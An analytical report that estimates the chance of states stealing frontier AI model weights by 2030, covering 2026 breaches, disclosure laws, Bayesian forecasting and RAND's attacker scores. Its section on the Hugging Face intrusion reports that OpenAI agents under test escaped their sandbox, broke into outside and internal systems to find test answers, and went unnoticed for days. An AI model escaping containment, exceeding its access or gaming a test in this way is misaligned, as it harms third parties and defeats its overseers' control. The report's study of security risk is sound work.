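Of these cases, Linwei Ding's comes closest to involving a government. Ding, a Google engineer, spent about a year from May 2022 copying internal documents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converting them to PDFs and uploading them to a private account. During that time he was setting up an AI company in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing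 trade secrets.

Economic espionage under American law requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, but not that the government ordered it. Ding's conviction therefore doesn't establish state theft as defined here, and he took no weights. The material he took could help a country build the computing systems needed to run stolen weights, and those systems are scarcer in China than weights are.

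The Google case also suggests that access to weights may not be the main reason insiders are a danger. Ding took documents, which he could read and carry out a few pages at a time. A weights file would have been thousands of times larger, and part of one would have been useless. However, Google took about a year and a half to notice Ding moving more than a thousand files, which gives little reassurance about its monitoring at the time.

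Criminals have a different reason to leave weights alone, since stolen keys can let them use AI models at somebody else's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), a running list kept by the security company Wiz, includes Fireworks among at least nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed incidents in October 2026. Infobae had counted 14 by early November. In several of these cases, the attackers wanted such keys. Wiz found no common flaw behind the break-ins and too little evidence to blame a single group.

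Infobae describes what happened to two stolen keys that Wiz traced. Someone tested each key with a single query within 30 minutes of getting it. One key was then used for 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked. Heavy use began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The other key turned up a week later with an apparent reseller and was used for 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. At list prices, the two victims' bills totaled more than $100,000.

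A thief with a stolen key can sell access to a leading model the same day because the model already runs on Amazon's chips, whereas a thief with stolen weights must first find chips to run them on. Google's security researchers, whose findings Greig summarises, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims and as much as $1 million in total. Because stolen keys can be this lucrative, a criminal who gets into a company's systems has little reason to stay and look for terabytes of weights.

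Criminals often break into AI companies but almost never take weights, perhaps only because keys are easier to sell. Their record is therefore weak evidence that weights are hard to take. A state that wants its own copy of a model, free of the developer's monitoring, can't get one by stealing a key.

The October break-ins are evidence about how attackers get in. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area where the two companies shared data. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, an attacker used the exposed key to copy records of coding sessions, some of which contained further credentials. The attacker used those to get into several of Cursor's internal tools and some archived code. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to plant a doctored version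 of Anthropic's coding extension in Cursor's marketplace, and up to 5,000 users received it.

So one supplier's lost key led, in a few steps, to malicious software on programmers' machines at many other companies. The doctored extension tried to install a backdoor. The attack did not reach Cursor's production systems, and no account of it mentions weights. But a patient attacker who wanted a frontier developer's weights could also start with a supplier's poorly guarded key, without having to breach the developer's own outer defences.

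Other reports concern the frontier developers directly. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, summarising an investigation by Vox, describes a recording device that was in an OpenAI meeting room for days before anyone found it. OpenAI had no indication that the suspected employee had improperly obtained weights, source code or customer data. The same article reports that the founders of a start-up got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages in under 12 hours. Neither incident is in the table, because a summary of another outlet's reporting is weak evidence. If the accounts are right, both intrusions reached conversations about models but not the models themselves, much like the 2023 hack.

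### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards deliberately lowered. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports that the models used a flaw in another company's software to get out of their test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the models had inferred that the site might hold solutions to the test.

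International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers during the intrusion. But the company's notice, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), listed only a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials as accessed. Nobody has reported that the agents took any model weights.

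The agents were looking for test answers, so the absence of stolen weights doesn't show that they couldn't have reached them. Most models on Hugging Face are free to download, so the risk is to the private repositories where companies keep unreleased models.

Someone who wants the weights of fifty small developers would ordinarily need fifty break-ins, but may need only one if a single host stores models for all fifty. Fireworks and Hugging Face are both hosts of this kind. The biggest developers don't keep their best weights on such sites, but they rent computing power from a few large cloud companies and sell their models through them, so their security depends partly on that of the cloud companies. Those companies are far better defended than a start-up, but a state could also justify spending much more to break into them.

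The agents also penetrated OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times. This part of the incident bears most on frontier weights. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff were unaware of the escape for several days. Files can move much faster than that; one person downloaded the leaked LLaMA models in 19 minutes.

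A foreign spy would have to work hard to get onto OpenAI's machines, where the agents were already running. OpenAI had also lowered the agents' safeguards on purpose. The incident is therefore better evidence about what happens after someone gets in than about the chance of getting in. The evidence on that point is bad for defenders, because the agents were numerous and active and still went unnoticed.

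### Khanna's letters and the missing state theft

In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna asked the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI what they knew about attempted theft by any hostile actor, Chinese or not, and what each company does to prevent it. Alper quotes him warning that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click, and that a hostile group without state backing could endanger everyone.

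The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no reply had become public by December 2026. As a member of the minority party, Khanna could not demand documents, so a company could answer privately, answer in part or ignore him. One would expect all five to stay publicly silent whether they had nothing to report or a great deal.

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee published a report on Chinese open-weight models. None of its five headline findings concerns stolen weights, and only one, on distillation, is about taking American technology. A committee eager to show Chinese wrongdoing would have had good reason to feature a confirmed theft, so the omission is some evidence that the committee didn't know of one. That evidence is weak because the report was about the spread of Chinese models in the American economy, and its classified annex could mention a theft.

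No state theft of frontier model weights is publicly confirmed as of December 2026. Alper's remark that few cases of weight theft by anyone are known still holds after the autumn's break-ins. Fireworks adds at most one case, involving criminals and other people's unfinished models.

### How long incidents stay hidden

The delay before the public learns of a theft is the time the company takes to notice it, plus the time after that before someone discloses it.

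The Ding case took so long to become public mostly because Google was slow to notice the uploads. Google began questioning him in December 2023, roughly 18 months after his first upload, and prosecutors announced the charges three months later. OpenAI staff knew about the company's breach by April 2023, but the company decided not to disclose it, and the public found out in July 2024 because insiders spoke to a reporter.

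Fireworks was quick on both counts after the breach it found on 6 October, but it still took 34 days to report that the intruder had reached models. The company said from the start that it was investigating, so there is no need to suspect concealment. Determining what an intruder accessed takes longer than detecting the intrusion. Greig reports that Notion heard about the incident on 2 November but learned only on 6 November that the intruders might have accessed its customers' data. Read and McCarthy write that a breach at Brev, a service owned by Nvidia, began on 4 October, and they added it to their list of public incidents on 2 November.

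Identifying the attacker can take even longer. Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July but could not name the attacker. OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as responsible on 21 July, and could do so quickly because it had the models' logs on its own servers. A foreign intelligence service would not share its logs. The public could know about a model theft for years without knowing that a state was responsible, and records would attribute it to an unidentified hacker.

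These few cases suggest a rough pattern in how long incidents take to become public. When someone posted the files online, the leak became public within two days. Breaches at companies that held other people's data became public within a few days to about a month. Hugging Face and Fireworks each published a first notice within a week, but Fireworks detected a second intrusion on 24 October, according to 杨, and did not disclose it until 9 November. The Brev breach appeared on the Wiz list about four weeks after it began. The two incidents in which a company lost only its own secrets, and nobody posted them, took 21 months and more than a year to become public.

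A covert theft of weights by a state would resemble those last two cases. A theft in June 2025 that took as long to surface as Ding's would become public in the spring of 2027. The absence of a confirmed case is therefore substantial evidence that no such theft happened in 2023 or 2024, but much weaker evidence about the past year or so, when the models most worth stealing appeared.

Even 21 months may underestimate how long a theft can stay hidden, because delays are known only for incidents that eventually became public. Ding was caught after he had begun publicly presenting himself as the head of a Chinese AI company, which a professional spy would have avoided. Two cases are also too few to support an average. They show that delays of more than a year happen at large, well-funded companies, but not how much longer the worst cases last.

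### Who has to report a theft, and to whom

A developer that discovered a theft of its weights in December 2026 would have few legal duties to tell anyone, and almost none to tell the public.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

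That condition excludes nearly every theft a state would want to commit, because copying a file doesn't itself hurt anyone. If a government stole the weights and used them for research, or kept them in case it needed them later, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft itself. A harmful use might follow years later, but someone would then have to connect it to the stolen copy.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Companies will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53 on weights by making theft reportable when there was demonstrable evidence that it raised the risk of serious harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to SB 53,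 so it is unlikely to close the reporting gap entirely.

The European Union comes closest to requiring companies to report thefts of model weights. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The Act's general definition of a serious incident focuses on harm to people, property, infrastructure and rights. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and explicitly includes the removal of weights. Companies that have signed the code have five days to report such a breach.

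OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this duty. Meta refused to sign, so it must follow the Act but not the five-day rule. Frontier developers may therefore report the thefts of most interest to Washington to an office in Brussels before any American regulator has a right to hear of them.

None of these reports goes to the public. California exempts them from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. European officials must protect confidential information that companies give them. A forecaster reading the news could therefore miss a theft that several regulators knew about.

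Stock market rules are the exception, because they require an American listed company to publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The attorney general can delay the disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety, and the theft of a frontier model by China would be a strong candidate for a delay. The company also makes the initial decision about whether an incident is material. For a business the size of Google's parent, the theft of a model might not be material if it lost no customers as a result.

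Laws on personal data produce most of the breach notices people receive. They generally don't apply to weights, because the theft of a model, however valuable, doesn't in itself expose anyone's personal information. These laws help explain why Fireworks had to contact its customers, and why OpenAI could justify saying nothing in 2023 on the grounds that no customer information was taken.

Without a clear duty to disclose a theft, a company has several reasons to keep quiet. An announcement could unsettle investors and business customers, and would raise questions about what else the thief had accessed. Investigators may ask the company to stay quiet so they can watch the intruder without alerting him. The company may also be unsure whether anything left its network, and few chief executives would announce the loss of their most valuable asset based only on a suspicion.

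Some pressures favour disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, and both have admitted that their own agents broke into other organisations' systems, so they don't suppress all bad news. A proven theft by China would strengthen the case for tighter controls on chip exports, which Anthropic has long supported. Large companies also leak. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for over a year, until a journalist reported it. A theft that hundreds of employees knew about would probably come out within a few years. One that the developer never noticed could stay hidden until the stolen model turned up or another government revealed what it knew.

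## From counted incidents to a yearly probability

As of December 2026, the public record contains two leaks of leading models and no confirmed state theft of weights. In September 2026, three US agencies that might know of a theft (CISA, the NSA and the FBI) instead accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Distillation isn't weight theft, so the count of confirmed state thefts stays at zero.

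Getting a sensible yearly probability from less than four years without a theft requires a rule for events that have happened rarely or never. Dividing zero thefts by the number of years gives a rate of zero, and so short a record can't justify concluding that no state will ever steal weights.

### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

The best-known rule comes from the 18th-century French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has happened in S of N trials, Laplace put the chance of it happening in the next trial at (S+1)/(N+2). This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If each year is a trial, then after four years without a theft, the chance of one in the fifth year is 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

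Laplace's rule requires a count of trials, but thefts have no natural trial like the day in the sunrise example. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, written for the research organisation Epoch, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) use an invented earthquake record to show that the rule's answer changes with the length of the trial. Suppose four years have passed without a theft, and a forecaster wants the chance of at least one in the next four. Treating the past four years as a single trial gives 33 per cent, using four yearly trials gives 44 per cent, and using 48 monthly trials gives just under 50 per cent.

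The record is the same each time, but the trial length also sets a starting belief that few people would choose on purpose. Laplace gave equal weight to every possible probability per trial, which implies a 50 per cent chance of a theft in the first trial. Before seeing any evidence, a forecaster who counts in four-year trials therefore puts the chance of a theft in the first four years at 50 per cent. One who counts in years puts it at 80 per cent, and one who counts in months puts it at 98 per cent.

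### A constant but unknown rate

Sevilla and Erdil address this by treating time as continuous. Suppose thefts happen independently, at a constant yearly rate λ. A forecaster who knew λ could calculate the chance of no theft in the next t years as exp(−λt). At a rate of one theft every ten years, for example, the chance of three years without a theft is exp(−0.3), or 74 per cent.

Nobody knows λ, so the forecaster has to average exp(−λt) over all possible rates, giving more weight to rates that fit the record better. The chance of exactly k events in T years is proportional to λ^k × exp(−λT). If k is zero, high rates fit badly because they would probably have produced a theft by now.

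The weight given to each rate also depends on the prior, which is how plausible the forecaster found that rate before looking at the record. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, proposed a prior proportional to 1/√λ. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011), which addresses the same problem for meteors, recommends this prior because it treats a rate and its inverse consistently, so forecasters get the same answer whether they work in thefts per year or years between thefts.

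Multiplying the two gives each rate a weight of λ^(k−½) × exp(−λT). The average of exp(−λt) under those weights is the ratio of two standard integrals, which simplifies to (T/(T+t))^(k+½). This is the chance of no event in the next t years, so:

**chance of at least one event in the next t years = 1 − (T/(T+t))^(k+½)**

*Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020) has a general formula for the chance of any given number of future events. Setting that number to zero gives the expression above. The ½ in the exponent has the same effect as adding half an imaginary event to the record.

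Sevilla and Erdil use k+1 instead. They start with a prior proportional to 1/λ and add one whole imaginary event, because otherwise a record with no events would imply that theft is impossible. The 1/√λ prior doesn't need this adjustment because, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out, it gives a usable answer for any record, including one with no events.

### The estimates to January 2030

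T is the 3.75 years from the LLaMA leak in March 2023 to December 2026, and t is the 3.08 years from then until January 2030. T/(T+t) is therefore 3.75/6.83, or 0.549.

For state thefts, k is 0 and the exponent is ½. The square root of 0.549 is 0.741, so the chance of at least one state theft by January 2030 is about 26 per cent. For leaks, k is 2 and the exponent is 2.5. Since 0.549^2.5 is 0.223, the chance of at least one more leak is about 78 per cent.

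The table also shows the results if the period starts in June 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3 to customers without giving them the weights. T is then 6.5 years.

| Clock starts | Events counted | Chance of another within 12 months | Chance of another by January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | No state thefts | 11% | 26% |
| March 2023 | Two leaks | 45% | 78% |
| June 2020 | No state thefts | 7% | 18% |
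| June 2020 | Two leaks | 30% | 62% |

The chance of a state theft is 11 per cent in the first year. If none occurs, the chance falls to 9 per cent in the second year, and after another year without a theft it falls to 8 per cent in the third, because each such year is a little more evidence that the rate is low.

The 78 per cent is the chance that someone will leak another leading model, as a 4chan user and a Mistral customer's employee did. To use it as the chance of a state theft, a forecaster would have to assume that states steal models about as often as careless or mischievous recipients leak them. The figure also depends heavily on which leaks are counted. Adding Llama 3.1 405B as a third leak raises it to 88 per cent, and dropping miqu lowers it to 59 per cent.

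### Where the clock starts

Starting the count at the LLaMA leak guarantees that the record contains at least one leak, which inflates the estimated yearly rate. If a town floods once a century and a resident starts keeping records on the day of a flood, his records a year later will show one flood a year, 100 times the long-run rate.

In such cases, Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving out the event that marks the start of the period. Without LLaMA, k is 1 and the chance of another leak falls from 78 to 59 per cent. Picking a start date that doesn't depend on any leak, such as GPT-3's release, also avoids the problem and gives 62 per cent with both leaks counted. The two results are close, so about 60 per cent is a better estimate for leaks than 78.

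The 26 per cent estimate doesn't have this bias, because the period it covers, which starts in March 2023, didn't begin with a state theft. The start date still matters, because starting in June 2020 adds 2.75 years with no counted incidents and lowers the estimate to 18 per cent. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends starting when the event became significantly more likely. If no date stands out, it suggests trying several and averaging the results, which here gives 22 per cent.

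One argument for the later date is that a government had less reason to steal GPT-3 in 2020 than to steal a leading model after ChatGPT had shown what such models could do. We can learn little about how hard weights are to steal from years when nobody wanted them. But OpenAI was already keeping GPT-3's weights private, so the earlier years still have some relevance.

### Counting companies as well as years

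A forecaster can also count company-years. Khanna wrote to five developers, which over 3.75 years makes 18.75 company-years. With no state thefts in that time, the chance that a state steals from one particular company by January 2030 is 1 − √(18.75/21.83), or about 7 per cent. For all five together, the next 3.08 years contain 15.4 company-years. T and t are both five times larger, so T/(T+t) is still 0.549 and the chance of at least one theft is still 26 per cent.

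The five companies' 7 per cent chances of theft aren't independent, because they all depend on the same unknown rate. If that rate is low, all five companies are fairly safe. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the chances as if they were independent, which would give about a 32 per cent chance of at least one theft.

Applying the formula to each company separately is a worse mistake, and it triples the estimate with no thefts on record. Each of the five companies has gone 3.75 years without a theft, so the formula gives each a 26 per cent chance, and five independent chances of 26 per cent combine to 78 per cent. A single use of the formula gives the same figure for two leaks. Each use adds half an imaginary theft, so five uses add two and a half, which is the same exponent as two real leaks plus the half from a single use.

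Company-years are useful when the number of companies changes. If an average of three companies held frontier weights between 2023 and 2026, and six will hold them until 2030, the chance of a state stealing weights from at least one of them rises from 26 to 38 per cent. This assumes that every company is an equally good target, but a state that wants only the best model might ignore the three companies with the weakest models.

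### Thefts that nobody has reported

So far, we have assumed that every theft is publicly known. Let q be the detection probability, the chance that a theft is publicly known by now. Known thefts then build up at a rate of λq, where λ is the rate of all thefts.

We can't estimate q from the count of known thefts alone. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with medical records. The same number of reported injuries could come from a few injuries with a high reporting rate or many with a low one. Telling these apart requires outside information, such as a sample in which every case was reported. No such sample exists for state thefts of weights, so the forecaster has to assume a value for q.

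If nobody knows of any thefts, T = 3.75 years of imperfect observation count as only qT years of perfect observation, and hidden thefts may have occurred at a rate of λ(1−q). The formula then gives the chance of no hidden theft so far as √(qT/(qT + (1−q)T)), which simplifies to √q because T cancels. The chance that a state has already stolen frontier weights is therefore 1 − √q, however long the record is.

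The forward estimate also changes, because qT replaces T. It is 1 − √(1.875/4.955), or 38 per cent, at q = 0.5, and 1 − √(0.75/3.83), or 56 per cent, at q = 0.2.

| Detection probability q | State theft has already happened | New state theft by January 2030 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 38% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 56% | 67% |

The last column is lower than it would be if the past and future chances were independent, because a higher rate would raise both.

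The delays in known cases give some idea of q. Linwei Ding's copying of Google's files took about 21 months to become public. If every theft took that long to come out, the public would know about all thefts up to March 2025 and none since. The record would then cover two of the 3.75 years, so q would be about 0.53. If half of all thefts never became public, q would fall to 0.27, and the chance that a theft had already happened would be 48 per cent.

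Choosing 0.5 is therefore fairly optimistic about detection. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed would probably choose a much lower value, judging by what they said about undisclosed state attacks. They were talking about state attacks in general, though, and a company that lost its most valuable asset might find it harder to keep the theft secret.

The probability of detecting a theft also depends on what the thief does with the weights. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. If a state published the stolen model or sold access to it, the developer could try the passphrase and identify the model as its own. A state that gave the model only to its own researchers would avoid this test, and the most strategically important thefts may be of this kind.

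The formula 1 − √q becomes misleading when q is very low. At q = 0.01, it gives a 90 per cent chance that a state has already stolen weights, and at q = 0 it gives certainty. That certainty is unjustified, because if nobody could ever detect a theft, the lack of known thefts would not be evidence either way. The error comes from the Jeffreys prior, which has no upper limit on the rate of theft and puts infinite total weight on high rates. Years without a known theft normally make high rates improbable, but when q is close to zero, such years provide little evidence against those rates, so the estimate stays high.

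### How much of the result comes from the prior

Even if every theft were detected, we could estimate the rate only very roughly from 3.75 years without one. Under the Jeffreys prior, the middle 90 per cent of plausible rates runs from one theft in about 1,900 years to one every two years.

With so few incidents on record, the estimate depends largely on the choice of prior. *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) compares three priors that a statistician might consider free of personal opinion: a uniform prior (which gives every rate the same weight), the Jeffreys prior, and the 1/λ prior. With no thefts on record, they give a 45, 26 and 0 per cent chance, respectively, of a state theft by January 2030. For the two leaks counted from March 2023, they give 83, 78 and 70 per cent, so two events are enough to bring the estimates within 13 percentage points of each other.

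Sevilla and Erdil's k+1 rule gives the same 45 per cent as the uniform prior. They acknowledge that the rule is too aggressive when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. State theft fits that description if developers' defences are good.

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects more broadly that supposedly neutral priors, including Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior, ignore what people already knew before the observations began. Laplace's rule would have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, a 50 per cent chance of collapsing in its first year, although everyone knew that new skyscrapers hardly ever collapse. The paper proposes choosing the first-year probability from similar past cases or common sense, then updating it as observations accumulate.

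Assuming a 5 per cent chance of state theft in the first year is equivalent to adding one imaginary theft and 19 imaginary years without one to the record. With the 3.75 real years without a theft included, the chance of a theft by January 2030 is 1 − 22.75/25.83, or 12 per cent. Assuming a first-year chance of 20 per cent gives 28 per cent, and assuming 2 per cent gives 6 per cent.

The observed years make little difference to a forecaster who starts with a prior of 5 per cent, lowering the estimate for the same period only from 14 per cent to 12. An informed prior is still an improvement, because the forecaster has to state the assumption and other people can argue with it. A Jeffreys prior contains an assumption of similar importance but looks neutral.

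All of these rules also assume that a theft will happen eventually. Jeffreys saw the corresponding problem in Laplace's rule and proposed reserving some initial probability for the possibility that a pattern has no exceptions. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane made a similar adjustment, and Wagenmakers (2023) finds the resulting predictions closer to common sense in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*.

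Suppose a forecaster initially gives even odds that no state will ever steal frontier weights, perhaps because distillation is cheaper, and otherwise starts with a first-year chance of 20 per cent. The estimated chance of theft by January 2030 then drops from 28 to about 10 per cent. Even odds seem too generous to both cautious defenders of the industry and sceptics, and argument may not settle the right figure, but any initial probability above zero that theft will never happen lowers the estimate.

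### When the danger changes

A constant rate simplifies the mathematics but is hard to believe for AI, partly because the weights may be growing more valuable. Transformer's July 2026 newsletter *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* argues that advanced models increasingly look like weapons. It also reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could give him only 16,000. Such a shortage makes stealing a model more attractive than training one, although a thief would still need chips to use it widely.

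Attackers' tools are improving too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they did in hours what would typically take a talented hacker a couple of weeks, according to people interviewed for Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. A state with similar models could attempt more break-ins with the same staff. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first, and developers have more reason to spend on security as their models become more valuable. Outsiders can't measure the net effect of these changes.

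The formula can at least show how much a change in the rate would matter. If the average rate until 2030 is c times the average rate since March 2023, ct replaces t. Halving the rate lowers the estimate from 26 per cent to 16. Doubling it gives 38 per cent and multiplying it by five gives 56, the same figures as for detection probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The forward estimate depends only on the ratio of c to the detection probability q. For a forecaster who expects the rate to double and believes that half of all thefts stay hidden, that ratio is four and the estimate is 52 per cent.

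Steady growth in the rate has a larger effect than these single steps. If the rate doubles every year, the lack of known state thefts in 2023 and 2024 provides almost no information about 2029, and the chance of a state theft by January 2030 rises to 67 per cent even assuming perfect detection. Doubling every year is only an illustration, but it isn't absurd in a field where models improve so quickly.

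Commenters on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* debated the same assumption in forecasts of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. One called it "utterly wrong" to give every year the same chance. Another replied that relaxing the assumption changes those forecasts little, because they depend mostly on the chance chosen for the first year. The assumption can matter more for weight theft, where allowing for growth can raise the estimate from 26 to 67 per cent.

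The assumption that thefts happen independently is also doubtful. A flaw in software that several developers use could let one state steal from all of them in the same month. These thefts would count only once, since one is enough to make the answer yes. A state that is waiting for a better model is a bigger problem for the estimate, because its past restraint is weak evidence of what it will do when that model exists.

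### Using the range to check a confident claim

With the Jeffreys prior, a constant rate and a detection probability between 0.2 and 1, the chance of a new state theft by January 2030 is between 18 and 56 per cent. An informed sceptic could estimate about 6 per cent, while someone who expects the danger to double every year could estimate as much as 67 per cent without assuming any hidden thefts. The estimates vary this widely because less than four years without a known case provides little evidence.

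The range is still useful for checking overconfident claims based on the record. Suppose a company's spokesman argues that the risk before 2030 must be below 1 per cent because no state has stolen frontier weights so far. Under the Jeffreys prior, it would take about 150 years without a theft to support that figure. The spokesman may still be right, but he would need evidence about defences or motives, such as the results of realistic attempts by hired testers to steal the weights.

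A claim of 90 per cent also needs outside support. If we start from no known thefts since March 2023, c/q would have to be about 120. That would be the case if, for example, the danger were about to become ten times as great and only one theft in twelve had become known. Two leaks that didn't involve a break-in provide little support for a value that high.

The method is weakest on timing. Because it assumes a constant rate, the next year is always the most likely one for the first theft, regardless of the date or which models exist. Two forecasters can agree on a 26 per cent chance of theft by January 2030 while one expects the danger to peak in 2027 and the other in 2029, and we cannot tell from the count of past incidents which of them is right.

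## How theft by a state differs from a leak

The two known leaks suggest roughly a 60 per cent chance of another by January 2030, or about 0.3 leaks a year. This rate doesn't apply directly to state theft, because a leak requires only that someone who received the file decides to share it, while a state theft requires a government that wants the weights enough to try to steal them and an operation that gets past the developer's defences. The yearly rate of state theft is the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the average chance that an attempt succeeds.

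### What a capable state can do

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives the most detailed public estimate of attackers' abilities. For each of 38 ways to attack a model, RAND scored how likely a single operation by each grade of attacker is to succeed against a single target. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table shows six of the 38, with the scores converted to percentages.

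| Route | OC1: amateurs | OC3: syndicates, insiders | OC4: standard state operations | OC5: top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding flaws in machine-learning software | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Bribing an insider | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
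| Getting into a network cut off from the internet | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Reconstructing weights from a model's answers | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

Amateurs get the lowest score on 28 of the 38 routes to stealing the weights, and their chance of success never exceeds 60 per cent. Top-priority state operations have more than an 80 per cent chance on 20 routes and less than a 40 per cent chance on only two, one of which is a military takeover of the site.

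The gap between criminals and states is smaller. A good syndicate matches a standard state operation at bribery and finding flaws in machine-learning software. States have an advantage on routes that need patience or legal power, such as placing an agent on the staff or pressuring the whole company. RAND counts eight routes in its text, but nine in its table, that only OC4 or OC5 operations have a realistic chance of using.

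These percentages are the chance that an attack brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain, not the chance of stealing a model. RAND also assumed that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 security, the most basic level. A better-defended company would lower the odds at every step. If a theft took five steps and each had an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole chain would work only 33 per cent of the time. But a state can try again by another route, and three independent attempts at 33 per cent each give a 70 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

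The scores for states are also the least certain. RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of whom commented on fewer than half of the routes, and it calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND disregarded any opinion that known evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a group couldn't carry out an attack it had already carried out. This rule is sensible, but it probably raised more scores than it lowered, because successful attacks leave more public evidence than failed ones. RAND itself, however, suspects that the scores for states are too low, because states are likely to have methods that none of its experts knew about.

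### How well AI companies defend their weights

The best-known estimate of AI companies' security dates from February 2024. In a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. He thought they could stop most opportunists but not every well-resourced criminal group, and that they weren't secure even against moderately resourced state attacks. That May, RAND (2024) listed its most urgent security measures, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. None was in wide use, although RAND thought companies could introduce all of them within a year.

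Companies have improved since then, but outsiders can't say by how much. In July 2026, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower security levels, but it had not audited the companies.

Anthropic made the clearest statement about its own limits in May 2025, when it introduced a stricter security standard, ASL-3, for its newest model. The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking, but explicitly excluded state programmes that single out Anthropic, for instance with newly invented attacks or a recruited insider. That level of protection is roughly SL3 in RAND's terms. In its 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warns that states might attack its systems, that spies might get jobs there under false names and that outsiders might pressure employees, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO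 filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Lawyers list every imaginable danger in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely any of these threats is.

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had warned its leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. According to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects they didn't work on. Three people said that employees often modified internal tools and that the company didn't always test those changes for security problems.

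In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Through those accounts they reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. Three people with a commercial AI model are much closer to OC2 or OC3 than to an intelligence service, so OpenAI's code was probably below SL3 that month.

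The weights may have been safer. OpenAI said the repository doesn't contain them and that it keeps its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. A company can have SL2 security for its code and better security for its weights, which are a few large files that most employees never need to copy. But someone who can read the code and internal messages learns who has access to the weights and how the company stores them, which would help in a later attempt to steal them.

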